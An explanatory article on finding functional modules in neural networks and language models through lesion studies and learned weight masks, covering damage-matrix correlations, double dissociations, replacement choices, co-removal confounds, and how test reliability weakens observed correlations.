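# Inferring functional modules in neural networks from correlated damage and learned weight masks

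## What can be learned from capabilities that fail together

In a lesion study of a neural network, researchers deliberately damage a trained network and measure what it can no longer do. One aim is to find functional modules, which are sets of internal parts that one capability or group of capabilities needs and the others do not. If arithmetic and programming get worse under the same lesions, and rhyming gets worse under different ones, then arithmetic and programming probably depend on some of the same parts. The main difficulty is that capabilities can also decline together for reasons that don't involve a module.

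### Networks, lesions and masks

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network has no labels showing which weights do what. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, worked with five language models of about a billion weights each, which is small for a language model.

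Weights belong to larger units. A neuron uses its own set of weights to combine many inputs into one number. An attention head is a block of weights that a language model uses to bring information from earlier words into the current one. A weight matrix is a table of weights that the network applies in one step. A lesion can remove a single weight or any of these larger units, and whatever it removes is called the *part*. The choice of part greatly changes the size of the problem. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* had between 234 and 1,188 parts when a part was an attention head or a whole block of neurons, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when a part was a single neuron.

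A weight mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Multiplying every weight by its entry removes the weights marked zero and keeps the rest, and what remains is a subnetwork. A lesion is any deliberate removal or corruption of part of the trained network, and a mask is a convenient way to make one. Roll and colleagues, for example, took one weight matrix in one layer and set a random 25, 50 or 75 percent of its weights to zero, or all of them. That fraction is the dose. (Their own word for it is severity, but severity is more useful as a name for how much harm a lesion does to the network overall, since a small dose in a bad place can do more harm than a large dose elsewhere.)

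A capability is something the network can do, measured by its score on a fixed set of test items. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at mathematics, writing code, swearing and rhyming. The loss in a capability is the intact network's accuracy minus the damaged network's.

### The damage matrix

Suppose a researcher makes five lesions, each in a fresh copy of the same network, and tests three capabilities after each. The losses go into a damage matrix, with one row per lesion and one column per capability. These invented numbers are percentage points of accuracy lost.

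| Lesion | Arithmetic | Code | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| Mean | 20 | 20 | 15 |

The arithmetic and code columns look similar at a glance. The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures this similarity. It is +1 when two columns have an exact linear relation and increase together, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they have an exact linear relation but one decreases as the other increases.

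To compute it, first subtract each column's mean. That leaves 10, −15, 0, −10, 15 for arithmetic and 5, −10, 0, −15, 20 for code. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products: 50 + 150 + 0 + 150 + 300 = 650. Then square the entries of each list and add those up, which gives 650 for arithmetic (the match with the first sum is a coincidence) and 750 for code. The correlation is

*r* = 650 / √(650 × 750) = 650 / 698.2 ≈ 0.93

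The same steps give a correlation of −0.68 between arithmetic and rhyming, and −0.58 between code and rhyming. So arithmetic and code would form a group, with rhyming outside it. A real study would use the same calculation but needs far more than five lesions.

When each lesion removes exactly one part and the lesions cover every part, a capability's column in the matrix is its sensitivity vector, the list of losses from removing each part.

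### Random lesions and learned masks

There are two ways to infer modules from damage. The first uses the method in the toy example with many more rows. Researchers make lesions at random, measure every capability after each one, and correlate the columns. Bair and colleagues collected data of this form by silencing random subsets of attention heads and measuring accuracy each time. Their purpose was slightly different, as they used regression to find which heads each task needs most. Silencing as few as five of these heads lowered performance on the target capability by up to 60 percent and left unrelated tasks largely intact.

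The second route learns one mask per capability instead of damaging weights at random. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a trained network and trained only the mask, pushing it to discard every weight the capability did not need. Two measures describe how much a pair of these masks overlaps. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights the masks share by the number kept by at least one of them. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the shared number by the size of the smaller mask. The two measures can differ widely when one mask is much larger than the other. In one of the paper's networks, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If every addition weight had also been a multiplication weight, IoMin would have been 1 and IoU only about 0.26.

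Researchers can also compare cross-effects by applying the mask for one capability and testing another. Csordás and colleagues trained a simple network to add two separate pairs of numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum, so random guessing is right about 1 percent of the time. With only the weights in the mask for the first pair, the network scored 100 percent on that pair and 1 percent on the other. When they inverted the mask, removing exactly those weights, accuracy on the first pair fell to 20 percent and accuracy on the second stayed at 94 percent.

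A lesion shows what a capability loses when certain parts are missing, whereas a mask shows which parts are enough to sustain it. Bair and colleagues saw this difference in preliminary experiments. Removing a few task-specific heads was enough to ruin performance on the task, but a network that kept those heads and lost most of the others also performed poorly.

### Where the reasoning comes from

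Neuropsychologists made this kind of inference long before artificial neural networks existed. They could not observe the mind's components directly, so they studied which abilities a brain injury took away and which it left. Two deficits that occur together form an association, while one that occurs without the other is a dissociation. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea back to the physician Bouillaud, who argued in 1825 that two activities are separate if injury can disrupt each without the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber gave it a working definition in 1955 under the name double dissociation, in which one lesion harms capability A and spares B, while another harms B and spares A.

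Associations had a poorer reputation, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains why. Two separate components may be so close together in the brain that almost any injury to one also damages the other, so their deficits occur together. Neurologists still argue about Gerstmann's syndrome, which combines confusion of left and right with trouble identifying fingers, calculating and writing. In *Gerstmann's Syndrome and Limb Apraxia*, Bertagnoli, Beccherle and colleagues (2025) report that some researchers attribute the combination to coincidence or to neighbouring networks. Their own patient had all four symptoms after a stroke, and they interpret the case as support for one core network underlying the symptoms, though a single injury that covers a wide area fits more than one of these accounts.

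Unlike a dissociation, an association is also vulnerable to a single solid counterexample, which counts heavily against a causal claim based on the correlation. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describe a theory that trouble with the sounds of words causes trouble reading made-up words. The theory was based on patients usually having both problems, but one patient, H.B., read made-up words normally despite severely impaired handling of word sounds.

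A dissociation in one direction is weak evidence too, since the harder of two tasks may simply fail first. Double dissociations usually rule out this explanation, but not always. Bates and colleagues give the example of two imaginary patients who have lost 25 and 70 percent of the same mental resource. If performance on one task declines steadily with the loss, while performance on the other holds up at first and then collapses, the mildly injured patient does better on the second task and the badly injured patient does better on the first. Damage to one system then looks like damage to two. The psychologist Tim Shallice's remedy, as Davies explains it, is to compare the patients with each other on each task and require that each patient beat the other on one of them. Lesions 1 and 4 in the toy matrix pass this test, because code loses 25 points under lesion 1 and 5 under lesion 4, while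 rhyming loses 5 under lesion 1 and 25 under lesion 4. Even then, a double dissociation only makes separate components the more likely explanation, and may not rule out others.

Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011), in *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, argue that any component that takes part in more than one task must produce associations, so a theory of the mind can hardly do without them. Abilities can also fail together because they depend on neighbouring brain regions, and they address this by studying many patients on the same tests. They cite a series of 51 people with semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of meanings, in whom loss of meaning went along with trouble reading irregular words such as "pint". At least one critic dismissed that result as accidental. The critic has a point, because more patients help only to the extent that their injuries fall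 in different places, and a disease tends to damage the same region in every patient.

An artificial network suits this method much better than a human patient does. The experimenter decides where the damage goes, can choose parts independently so that neighbouring parts are no more likely to be damaged together than distant ones, and can repeat the procedure thousands of times. Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions. Neuropsychologists also have to assume that all their patients had the same mental architecture before injury and that the brain did not reorganise itself afterwards. In an artificial network, both assumptions hold by construction when every lesion starts from an identical copy and no retraining follows. But location can still confound the results if the parts are large, because removing a whole weight matrix removes unrelated weights together.

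The list of human syndromes does not carry over to language models. Roll and colleagues compared 306 texts by people with 255 by language models, all scored for the same symptoms of language loss. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms showed at least a modest tendency to occur together, compared with three in the models' texts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which used a classifier to choose its lesions, reports heavily entangled impairments alongside some discrete circuits, so the amount of clustering may depend a lot on how the network is damaged. Either way, researchers have to find a network's groups of capabilities from its own damage matrix.

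### Four explanations of a shared decline

Suppose a study finds that arithmetic and code performance decline together, with a correlation of 0.93 across thousands of lesions. This result has at least four possible explanations, and researchers have to tell them apart before they can say what the group means.

1. The two capabilities use the same weights for the same operation. Both might rely on one mechanism for carrying an intermediate result forward, for instance. This is what most people hope to find. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) states a result of this kind in its title, for the rules that make words in a sentence match. The effect of damage there was not large, however. In one check, overwriting the 1 percent of units most tied to a grammatical phenomenon with average values cost 7.88 percent of performance, against 5.82 percent for random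 units.

2. They use the same weights for different operations. A weight can serve two purposes, and damage to it then harms both. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what the network did with them. Addition and multiplication, which used the same inputs and outputs, shared weights mainly in the first and last layers, while two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs shared few. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that functions with neurons in common can still be separable, if one removes particular patterns of activity across many neurons instead of removing the neurons.

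3. Both need a common prerequisite. A patient who cannot see well will do badly at reading and at naming pictures, and nobody would conclude that reading and naming are one faculty. A language model has to take in the question before it can do a sum or write a program. Parts that do this sort of work tend to be universal parts, whose removal harms nearly every capability. Bair and colleagues found attention heads like this. Li and Subramani found that by one method of selecting heads and blocks, removing the set chosen for a task cost that task only 0.7 points more accuracy, on average, than removing a set chosen for some other task. The line between a prerequisite and a shared operation is partly a matter of degree: it depends on how many other capabilities need the same thing.

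4. The whole network has broken down. Some damage leaves a language model repeating one phrase over and over, and a model in that state fails every test it takes. The lesion need not be big. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that a handful of critical neurons can cripple a model, while randomly silencing 1,000 neurons in a neighbouring layer caused no collapse. A few rows of this kind can swamp a damage matrix. Add to the toy example a sixth lesion that costs all three capabilities 90 points, and the correlation between arithmetic and rhyming goes from −0.68 to +0.85.

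## Choosing what to damage and how

A damage matrix can only separate capabilities that the lesions affect differently. Before making the first lesion, a researcher has to decide what kind of part to remove, how to pick the parts, how many to remove at once, and what to replace them with. These decisions limit what the researcher can infer when capabilities decline together.

### Which part to remove

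A single weight is the smallest part of a network that can be damaged. Weight-level lesions match a learned weight mask entry for entry, which makes the two methods easy to compare. But there are far too many weights to remove one at a time, so researchers remove them in bulk and learn little about any one of them.

Neurons are a good compromise as the unit to damage. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) disabled neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks that covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much each neuron mattered, disabled the top 0.1 percent, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks from other domains.

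Attention heads are fewer still, so a study can remove each one many times. Researchers also know what heads do in general, which makes the results easier to interpret. But head lesions don't damage neurons, so they will miss any module made of neurons.

Damaging whole weight matrices is useful for questions about the network's design, such as whether damage to attention looks different from damage to the blocks of neurons. It is a poor way to find modules, because it removes unrelated weights together. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged weights across several matrices at once. Each layer of their model works on a list of 5,120 numbers, and a lesion to one position in the list damaged all the weights in the layer tied to that position. This design can't separate attention from the neuron blocks, since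 every lesion damages both.

The best part to damage is generally the smallest one that still produces a measurable loss, because a researcher can add up results from neurons to describe a layer but cannot recover them from a result for the whole layer.

### Random parts, blocks or targets

Picking parts independently at random keeps any two from being damaged together more often than chance, especially if the draws are balanced so that each part is damaged equally often. But the effects of scattered damage can be too small to measure. When Bair and colleagues silenced five random attention heads in a model with 8 billion weights, scores fell by only 0.2 percent on a broad knowledge test and by 6 ± 6 percent on school mathematics problems.

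Damaging a block of weights, such as a whole matrix, does more harm than damaging the same number of weights chosen at random. In one model, Roll and colleagues found that removing whole matrices made the answers shorter and less varied, while removing equally many weights at random did not have the same effect. Damaging blocks therefore makes effects easier to detect, but it brings back the problem of unrelated neighbours.

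The third option is to target parts that already look important for some capability, as Han and colleagues did. Very little damage then has large effects. This approach is better for testing a proposed module than for discovering one, because the researcher has already used the capabilities to choose what to damage.

Any damage scheme needs more than one random draw per condition. Roll and colleagues tested this by removing a random 75 percent of a matrix's weights several times, and found that which weights they removed mattered nearly as much as which matrix the weights came from. On simple features of the text, such as length and repetition, lesions to an attention matrix and to matrices in the neuron blocks differed by 2.51 units on average, while two random draws from the same matrix differed by 2.42. When they scored symptoms of language loss instead, the gap was a little clearer, at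 0.173 between matrices and 0.135 between draws from the same matrix.

### How large a dose

If the dose is too small, every entry in the damage matrix is close to zero and the correlations are mostly noise. If it is too large, every capability fails and there is nothing left to tell them apart. The useful range lies in between, and it moves with the size of the model. Roll and colleagues got plenty of symptoms from single-layer lesions in models of a billion weights, but no detectable symptoms from them in a model of 7 billion, where they had to damage several layers at once. A short pilot at four or five doses is cheap and avoids wasting the main study. (Mixing doses in the final data has its own danger, since a larger dose tends to hurt all capabilities together.)

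Damaging more neurons also makes targeted lesions less specific. Han and colleagues compared the sets of most important neurons for each pair of tasks, measuring overlap as intersection over union (IoU). With the top 0.05 percent of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. With the top 5 percent, the ratio was 1.4, mainly because overlap between domains rose from 2.4 to 10.2 percent. Chance explains only some of that rise, since two random sets of 5 percent would have an IoU of about 2.6 percent. The rest probably comes from neurons that contribute a little to many tasks.

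### What to put in place of the part

The simplest replacement is zero. The trouble, as Li and Subramani point out, is that zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to think the network treats it as neutral. Suppose a neuron outputs 4, 5 or 6 depending on the input, and 5 on average. Later layers have adjusted to receiving something near 5. Setting the neuron to zero removes the constant 5 as well as the variation around it, although only the variation carries information about the input. Setting it to 5 removes the variation alone. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses this for attention heads by splitting a head's output into two terms,

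output = *μ* + *δ*(*x*)

where *μ* is the average and *δ*(*x*) is the part that changes with the input *x*. Zero deletes both terms and the average deletes only *δ*(*x*).

Replacing a neuron's output with its average has problems too. A neuron that outputs 0 half the time and 10 the other half has an average of 5, a value it never takes. The average also depends on which texts the researcher uses to compute it. If each capability gets an average from its own test items, one row of the damage matrix contains a slightly different lesion in every column, so using one common set of texts is safer. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that the versions of mean replacement feasible in its setting barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It uses zero instead, and takes a large loss as evidence only that completely removing those heads harms the model.

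Han and colleagues mainly replaced a neuron's value with the one it takes on a nearly identical problem with a different answer, for example 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. This disturbs whatever distinguishes the two problems and leaves alone whatever they have in common, including the fact that both are sums. The method therefore helps keep common prerequisites out of the results, but it is poorly suited to finding universal parts. It also requires a matched partner for every test item.

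The choice of replacement often makes little difference in practice. When Bair and colleagues silenced the five heads most important for school mathematics, scores on those problems fell by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with averages. Han and colleagues also got similar results with all three replacements. But zeros and averages can agree simply because the averages are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports correlations between the losses from the two methods of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in a sixth and only 0.541 in GPT-2, an older model. In the five models with near-perfect agreement, the average outputs were within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two lesions were practically the same. GPT-2's averages were often well away from zero, which makes it the more informative test.

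The same caution applies to weights. Roll and colleagues replaced weights with the mean of the whole matrix and found much the same contrast between attention and neuron-block lesions as when they used zeros (a similarity of 0.81, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated). But that mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so this was close to setting them to zero. When they used the mean of each row or column instead, the similarity was about 0.4.

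Noise damages a part without removing it. Yang and colleagues multiplied each affected weight by 1 plus a random number, whose standard deviation ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. Even the lowest setting reverses the sign of about 18 percent of those weights. Yang and colleagues wanted to reproduce the naming errors of stroke patients, and noise did this better than setting weights to zero. The number of patients that the damaged model could match varied by 5.3 percent between random draws with noise, and by 23.6 percent with zeros. This comparison is rough, because each method had only six to ten draws and a third method, which also set weights to zero, varied by 9.5 percent. They take the stability of noise to mean that it hardly matters which units are damaged. That is useful for modeling patients, but a method for finding modules needs lesions whose effects depend on their location.

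The last option, scaling, multiplies weights by a number below one. When a researcher scales every weight in the network, the lesion has no location and can't reveal a module. Researchers can also scale the remaining weights *up* after removing others. At a dose of 75 percent, multiplying the remaining weights by four would keep the total signal about the same on average. Roll and colleagues decided against this because amplifying those weights would add a second change to the lesion.

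### Whether the type of damage changes the result

Psychologists faced a version of this question long before large language models. They build small neural networks, called connectionist models, to imitate human abilities, then damage them to imitate patients with brain damage. Many assumed that the type of damage made no difference, and several early comparisons supported them. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested the assumption on two well-known models and found that it held for only one.

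One model of object knowledge had to name objects from their visual features. Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies on each of two lists of objects and features, then damaged every copy in four ways and compared its naming of animals with its naming of artefacts, such as tools and vehicles.

| Type of damage | First training list | Second training list |
|---|---|---|
| Cut random connections | No difference | Artefacts worse |
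| Add noise to all connections | Animals much worse | Animals worse |
| Remove random units | Animals slightly worse | Artefacts slightly worse |
| Scale down all connections | Animals slightly worse | Artefacts slightly worse |

The small effects in the last two rows were unreliable across further versions of the second list that Guest and colleagues generated. The first two rows are more important. With the second list, cutting connections hurt artefacts more and noise hurt animals more. The model has a single shared store, and neither type of damage targeted a particular region of it, but someone who saw only the scores might take this for a double dissociation and conclude that the model stores animals and artefacts in different places. The training data partly explain the result. Animals had about 42 features each in the first list and 36 in the second, and when the researchers raised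 that number in lists of the second kind, they got the first list's results again.

The other model had learned to make tea and coffee step by step. The researchers damaged it in five ways, the four above plus noise in the units' outputs, and all but scaling produced the same pattern of errors. After mild damage, the model tended to leave out a whole stage when making coffee and to insert a stage that didn't belong when making tea. Severe damage mostly produced disorder within the stages. Scaling had no effect until the multiplier dropped below 0.88 for coffee or 0.49 for tea, and then it caused only omissions.

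The type of damage sometimes changes the behavioural result, and it is hard to predict when it will. A damage matrix should use one type throughout, because otherwise differences between rows may reflect the type of damage rather than its location. Repeating some of the lesions with a second type shows whether the same groups appear.

### States the network never met in training

With all of these methods, a lesion causes later layers to receive numbers unlike any they received in training. What those layers do next may be a reaction to the strange input, and need not reveal what the missing part normally did. After one of Roll and colleagues' lesions, a model answered a question with little more than the word "the" repeated over and over, which is not good evidence that the missing matrix normally prevents such repetition.

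They reply by treating the pattern of losses after a lesion as a controlled stress test of the model, not as a record of the part's normal function. This is reasonable but concedes a lot, because a stress test can show that a capability fails without a part and still leave open what the part contributes in the undamaged model.

The objection also has less force when a capability survives a lesion than when it fails. A surviving capability doesn't need the missing part, even if the network's internal state is odd, whereas a failure could be due to either the missing part or the odd state. A double dissociation includes a survival under each lesion, so it holds up fairly well. A group based only on joint failures is much more open to the objection, and the best safeguard is to check that the lesions that harm the group leave something else working.

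### Parts that always go missing together

Suppose arithmetic depends only on part A and rhyming only on part B, and removing either part lowers the score for the capability that depends on it by 20 points. If every lesion removes both parts or neither, the two scores have a correlation of 1 and the capabilities look like a single module. The data would be the same if both capabilities depended only on A.

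Partial overlap produces a weaker version of the same error. Say that out of 100 lesions, 45 remove both parts, 45 remove neither, 5 remove only A and 5 remove only B. The correlation between losing A and losing B is then

*r* = (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 0.8

and the correlation between arithmetic and rhyming is also 0.8, although they share nothing. Making 10,000 lesions in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

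A stroke cuts off the blood supply to the tissue that one vessel feeds, destroying that tissue whatever its function. Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, looked for regions that tended to be damaged together in the brain scans of 70 stroke patients. They found 17 interpretable clusters, which largely followed the branches of the main artery on the side of the brain. They then simulated deficits that each depended on one tiny point in the brain, and used the patients' real lesions to try to locate that point. Across about 57,000 points, the estimates were off by 16 millimetres on average.

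Geneticists have a similar problem when they disable genes one at a time in hundreds of cancer cell lines and measure how badly each line grows. If two genes matter to the same lines, they probably work together. *FIREWORKS* (Amici, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) listed each gene's 100 strongest correlations across 739 cell lines. The typical gene had about six times more partners on its own chromosome than expected, and for more than 1,000 genes every top partner was a neighbour. The likely cause is that the tool disables a gene by cutting the DNA, which can itself harm the cell by an amount that depends on the region. A method that silences genes without cutting showed hardly any excess of partners on the same chromosome.

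They corrected for this by subtracting half the median score of 40 neighbouring genes from each gene's score. Presumed false partners fell from 23 to 3 percent of a gene's top 50, and known relationships became slightly easier to detect. Subtraction can also erase real groups of neighbouring genes that share a function, which is presumably why they exempted clusters of duplicated genes.

In a neural network, the experimenter determines which parts are damaged together, as blood vessels do in the brain. Lesions that always remove whole layers will link any capabilities that use the same layer, even if they use different neurons in it. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but were largely different neurons. Whole-layer lesions would probably have merged the three into one module. Reusing a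 random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can cause a similar but less obvious problem, because two matrices of the same shape may then lose weights in exactly the same positions every time.

The solution is to vary the lesions so that each part is sometimes missing while its neighbours are intact. This is worth checking before looking at any capability, by correlating the columns of the lesion table, which lists the parts that each lesion removed. Parts whose columns have a correlation near 1 are effectively a single part in the study.

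| Design choice | What it allows a researcher to infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove neurons or heads independently | Which of them a capability needs | Modules in parts that no lesion touched |
| Remove whole matrices or layers | That capabilities need something in the same block | Whether they need the same thing |
| Target parts important to one capability | Whether other capabilities need them too | Groups that nobody proposed beforehand |
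| Replace with zero | Need for the part's entire output | Whether lost information or a missing constant did the harm |
| Replace with the average | Need for the part's response to the input | Need for its constant output |
| Swap in the value from a paired problem | Need for what distinguishes the pair | Shared prerequisites |
| Add noise | How capabilities decline under partial damage | Location, if it hardly matters where the noise goes |
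| Scale every weight | How well each capability tolerates a weaker signal | Location |

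## Measuring what each lesion costs

Every entry in a damage matrix is a difference between two test scores, so the choice of tests and scoring method can produce false groups of capabilities or hide real ones.

### Choosing the capabilities

A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 56 published tests to 53 language models and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings from tests of the same capability. One test of social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. These correlations are across different models, not lesions of one model, so the same tests might not fail together under damage, but they are still a good reason not to rely on the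 tests' names.

The usual safeguard is to include at least two independently written tests of each capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the requirement that measures of one capability correlate more with each other than with measures of other capabilities. If two arithmetic tests correlate across lesions no more strongly than either does with a rhyming test, they can't be used to determine which capabilities arithmetic groups with.

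### Accuracy, log-probability and rated symptoms

Accuracy is the easiest score to interpret, but it reduces each answer to right or wrong. Suppose a lesion lowers the probability a model gives the correct option from 0.90 to 0.40, while each of the three wrong options gets 0.20. The model still picks the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. On another item, where the best two options are nearly tied, a tiny shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) found that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, the smaller the model's margin in favour of the correct answer, the more the result on that item varied between random seeds (*r* = −0.57). On another test, HellaSwag, the correlation was only −0.08, probably because its designers had filtered the items until nearly all the margins were small.

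Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, measured in nats. The fall from 0.90 to 0.40 lowers it by ln(0.90 / 0.40) = 0.81 nats, so damage can show up in this score even when accuracy doesn't change. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends replacing accuracy with a continuous score such as this because it separates real differences from noise better.

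Log-probability has no lower limit, so a few items with very large drops can dominate the average. If the probability of one item in 100 falls from 0.90 to 0.0001 and the others don't change, the mean loss is 0.09 nats, the same as if every item had lost 9 percent of its probability. The score also falls when the model prefers a different wording of the right answer, and it can change a lot while the model's behaviour hardly changes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained masks to make a model find the speech of one group of patients more probable and that of other groups less probable. This worked on new speakers in 90 of 126 experiments, but the model's own answer took on the intended impairment in only 25.

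To rate symptoms, a person or a language model reads the damaged model's free text and marks what is wrong with it. These ratings show how a capability fails, which neither of the other scores does, but raters disagree. In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) asked speech-language pathologists to mark 19 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, as present or absent in short texts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged with more weight on common symptoms, kappa was 0.286 between experts and 0.255 between a language model and the experts' consensus. The unweighted averages were 0.061 and 0.794. The second was so high because the language model got perfect marks for never reporting symptoms that never occurred.

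A language model used as a judge can also mistake a general breakdown for a specific symptom. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, experts classed 77 answers from models with altered internal activity as machine failures rather than patient-like speech, but the judge gave only 23 of them the same label.

### Floors and ceilings

Guessing on a test with four options gives 25 percent, so a capability that starts at 65 percent can lose 40 points before it reaches chance, while one that starts at 35 percent can lose only 10. Once a lesion has reduced two capabilities to chance, a far more harmful lesion produces the same two entries in the matrix.

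The older base models in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, GPT-2 XL and four Pythia models, were already near chance before any damage, scoring between 24 and 30 percent on four-option history questions. Accuracy could therefore hardly show a loss, but log-probability could. Scores near chance also vary less between measurements for purely arithmetical reasons, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* points out, so a steady score there may be mistaken for robustness.

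A strict scoring rule can itself create a floor effect. When the researchers asked an intact Llama-2 chat model to repeat the word "breakfast", it replied "Sure! Breakfast." and failed because the rule required an exact match. Both intact Llama-2 models scored 0 out of 5 on repetition, so no lesion could lower their scores.

Ceiling effects hide early losses. If the intact model gets 99 percent on easy sums and scores the right answer far above the alternatives, a lesion can remove most of that margin before accuracy falls. The best items are those on which the intact model does well but not perfectly, and on which a typical lesion leaves it clearly above chance.

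Researchers sometimes divide the loss by the room available:

proportional loss = (intact − damaged) / (intact − chance)

A fall from 65 to 45 percent and a fall from 35 to 30 percent both give a score of 0.5. The score puts the tests on a common scale but doesn't make them equally reliable. With 100 items, a chance error of four or five points is normal, and for the second test that is nearly half the available range.

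### How one resource can look like two

When tests differ in difficulty, damage to one resource can look like damage to two in a damage matrix, as it did in Bates and colleagues' two imaginary patients. Suppose two tests share a resource, but one is harder and needs more of it. Four lesions leave 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the resource. The accuracies below are invented, with losses in brackets.

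| Resource left | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 80 |
| 80% | 97 (1) | 60 (20) |
| 60% | 92 (6) | 40 (40) |
| 40% | 70 (28) | 28 (52) |
| 20% | 40 (58) | 25 (55) |

The lesion that leaves 60 percent of the resource nearly produces a dissociation, although there is only one resource to damage. Comparing losses row by row is even more misleading, because it suggests a double dissociation. The mildest lesion lowers the score more on the hard test, and the most severe lesion lowers it more on the easy test, because the hard test has reached its floor. This pattern does not meet Shallice's criterion, since scores on both tests are lower after the severe lesion than after the mild one.

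The correlation between the two columns of losses is only 0.83, even with no noise and a completely shared resource. The four lesions are in the same order on both tests, so their rank correlation is 1. Computing rank correlations is therefore a quick check for this problem, though it doesn't help with lesions that tie at the floor.

Another approach is to match the tests in advance. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examines whether removing part of a model's internal activity harms its grasp of who did what to whom (binding) more than its memory for who fits a description (recall). The design requires the intact model to be about equally accurate on both, and measures the difference in relative loss:

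Δ = (*B*₀ − *B*₁) / *B*₀ − (*R*₀ − *R*₁) / *R*₀

Here *B* and *R* are the scores for binding and recall, with 0 marking the intact model and 1 the damaged one. If binding falls from 4 to 2 and recall from 4 to 3, then Δ = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The baseline is a random removal of the same size. Matching the two tests on intact accuracy improves the comparison, but their scores can still decline along different curves. It is safer to write easy and hard items for both capabilities, and to accept a dissociation only if it appears both when the binding test is easier and when the recall test is easier.

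### What noise does to a correlation

Take a test with 100 items on which a damaged model's true accuracy is 70 percent. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046

or about 4.6 points. Now suppose the true damage varies between lesions with a standard deviation of 3 points. Squaring both figures gives a variance of 9 for the real differences and 21 for the error. Reliability is the share of the total variance that is real:

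reliability = 9 / (9 + 21) = 0.30

(Error in the intact model's score doesn't count here, because it moves the whole column up or down together and leaves correlations alone.)

Noise pulls correlations toward zero. The attenuation formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, gives the size of the effect:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If every lesion damages two capabilities equally and both tests have a reliability of 0.30, the expected correlation between the measured damage scores is 1 × √(0.30 × 0.30) = 0.30. Testing more lesions makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to the true correlation of 1. Adding items to both tests raises their reliability, and therefore the expected correlation, to 0.63 with 400 items and 0.81 with 1,000.

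Unequal reliability can also change which capabilities group together. Two capabilities with a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.9 each will have an observed correlation of 0.54. Two others with a true correlation of 0.9, but reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, will have an observed correlation of only 0.47, so the more closely related pair will appear less related.

The standard error of 4.6 points is a cautious estimate because it assumes that each score comes from a fresh sample of items. A lesion study normally uses the same items each time, and the results on many of them never change. If 60 items are always right, 20 are always wrong and 20 are right half the time, accuracy still averages 70 percent, but the standard error is 2.2 points and the reliability is 0.64. It is therefore better to measure reliability than to assume it. One way is to split each test's items randomly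 into halves, correlate the two halves' scores across lesions, and estimate the full test's reliability as 2*r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is that correlation. A correlation of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.67.

Dividing an observed correlation by √(reliability of A × reliability of B) should undo the attenuation, but it is risky when the reliabilities are low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tried it on two measures of how hard images are for a network to classify. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1, which is impossible. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. In simulations with 500 units (lesions, in this setting), their more careful version of the correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With low reliabilities and few units, it mostly left the correlation uncorrected.

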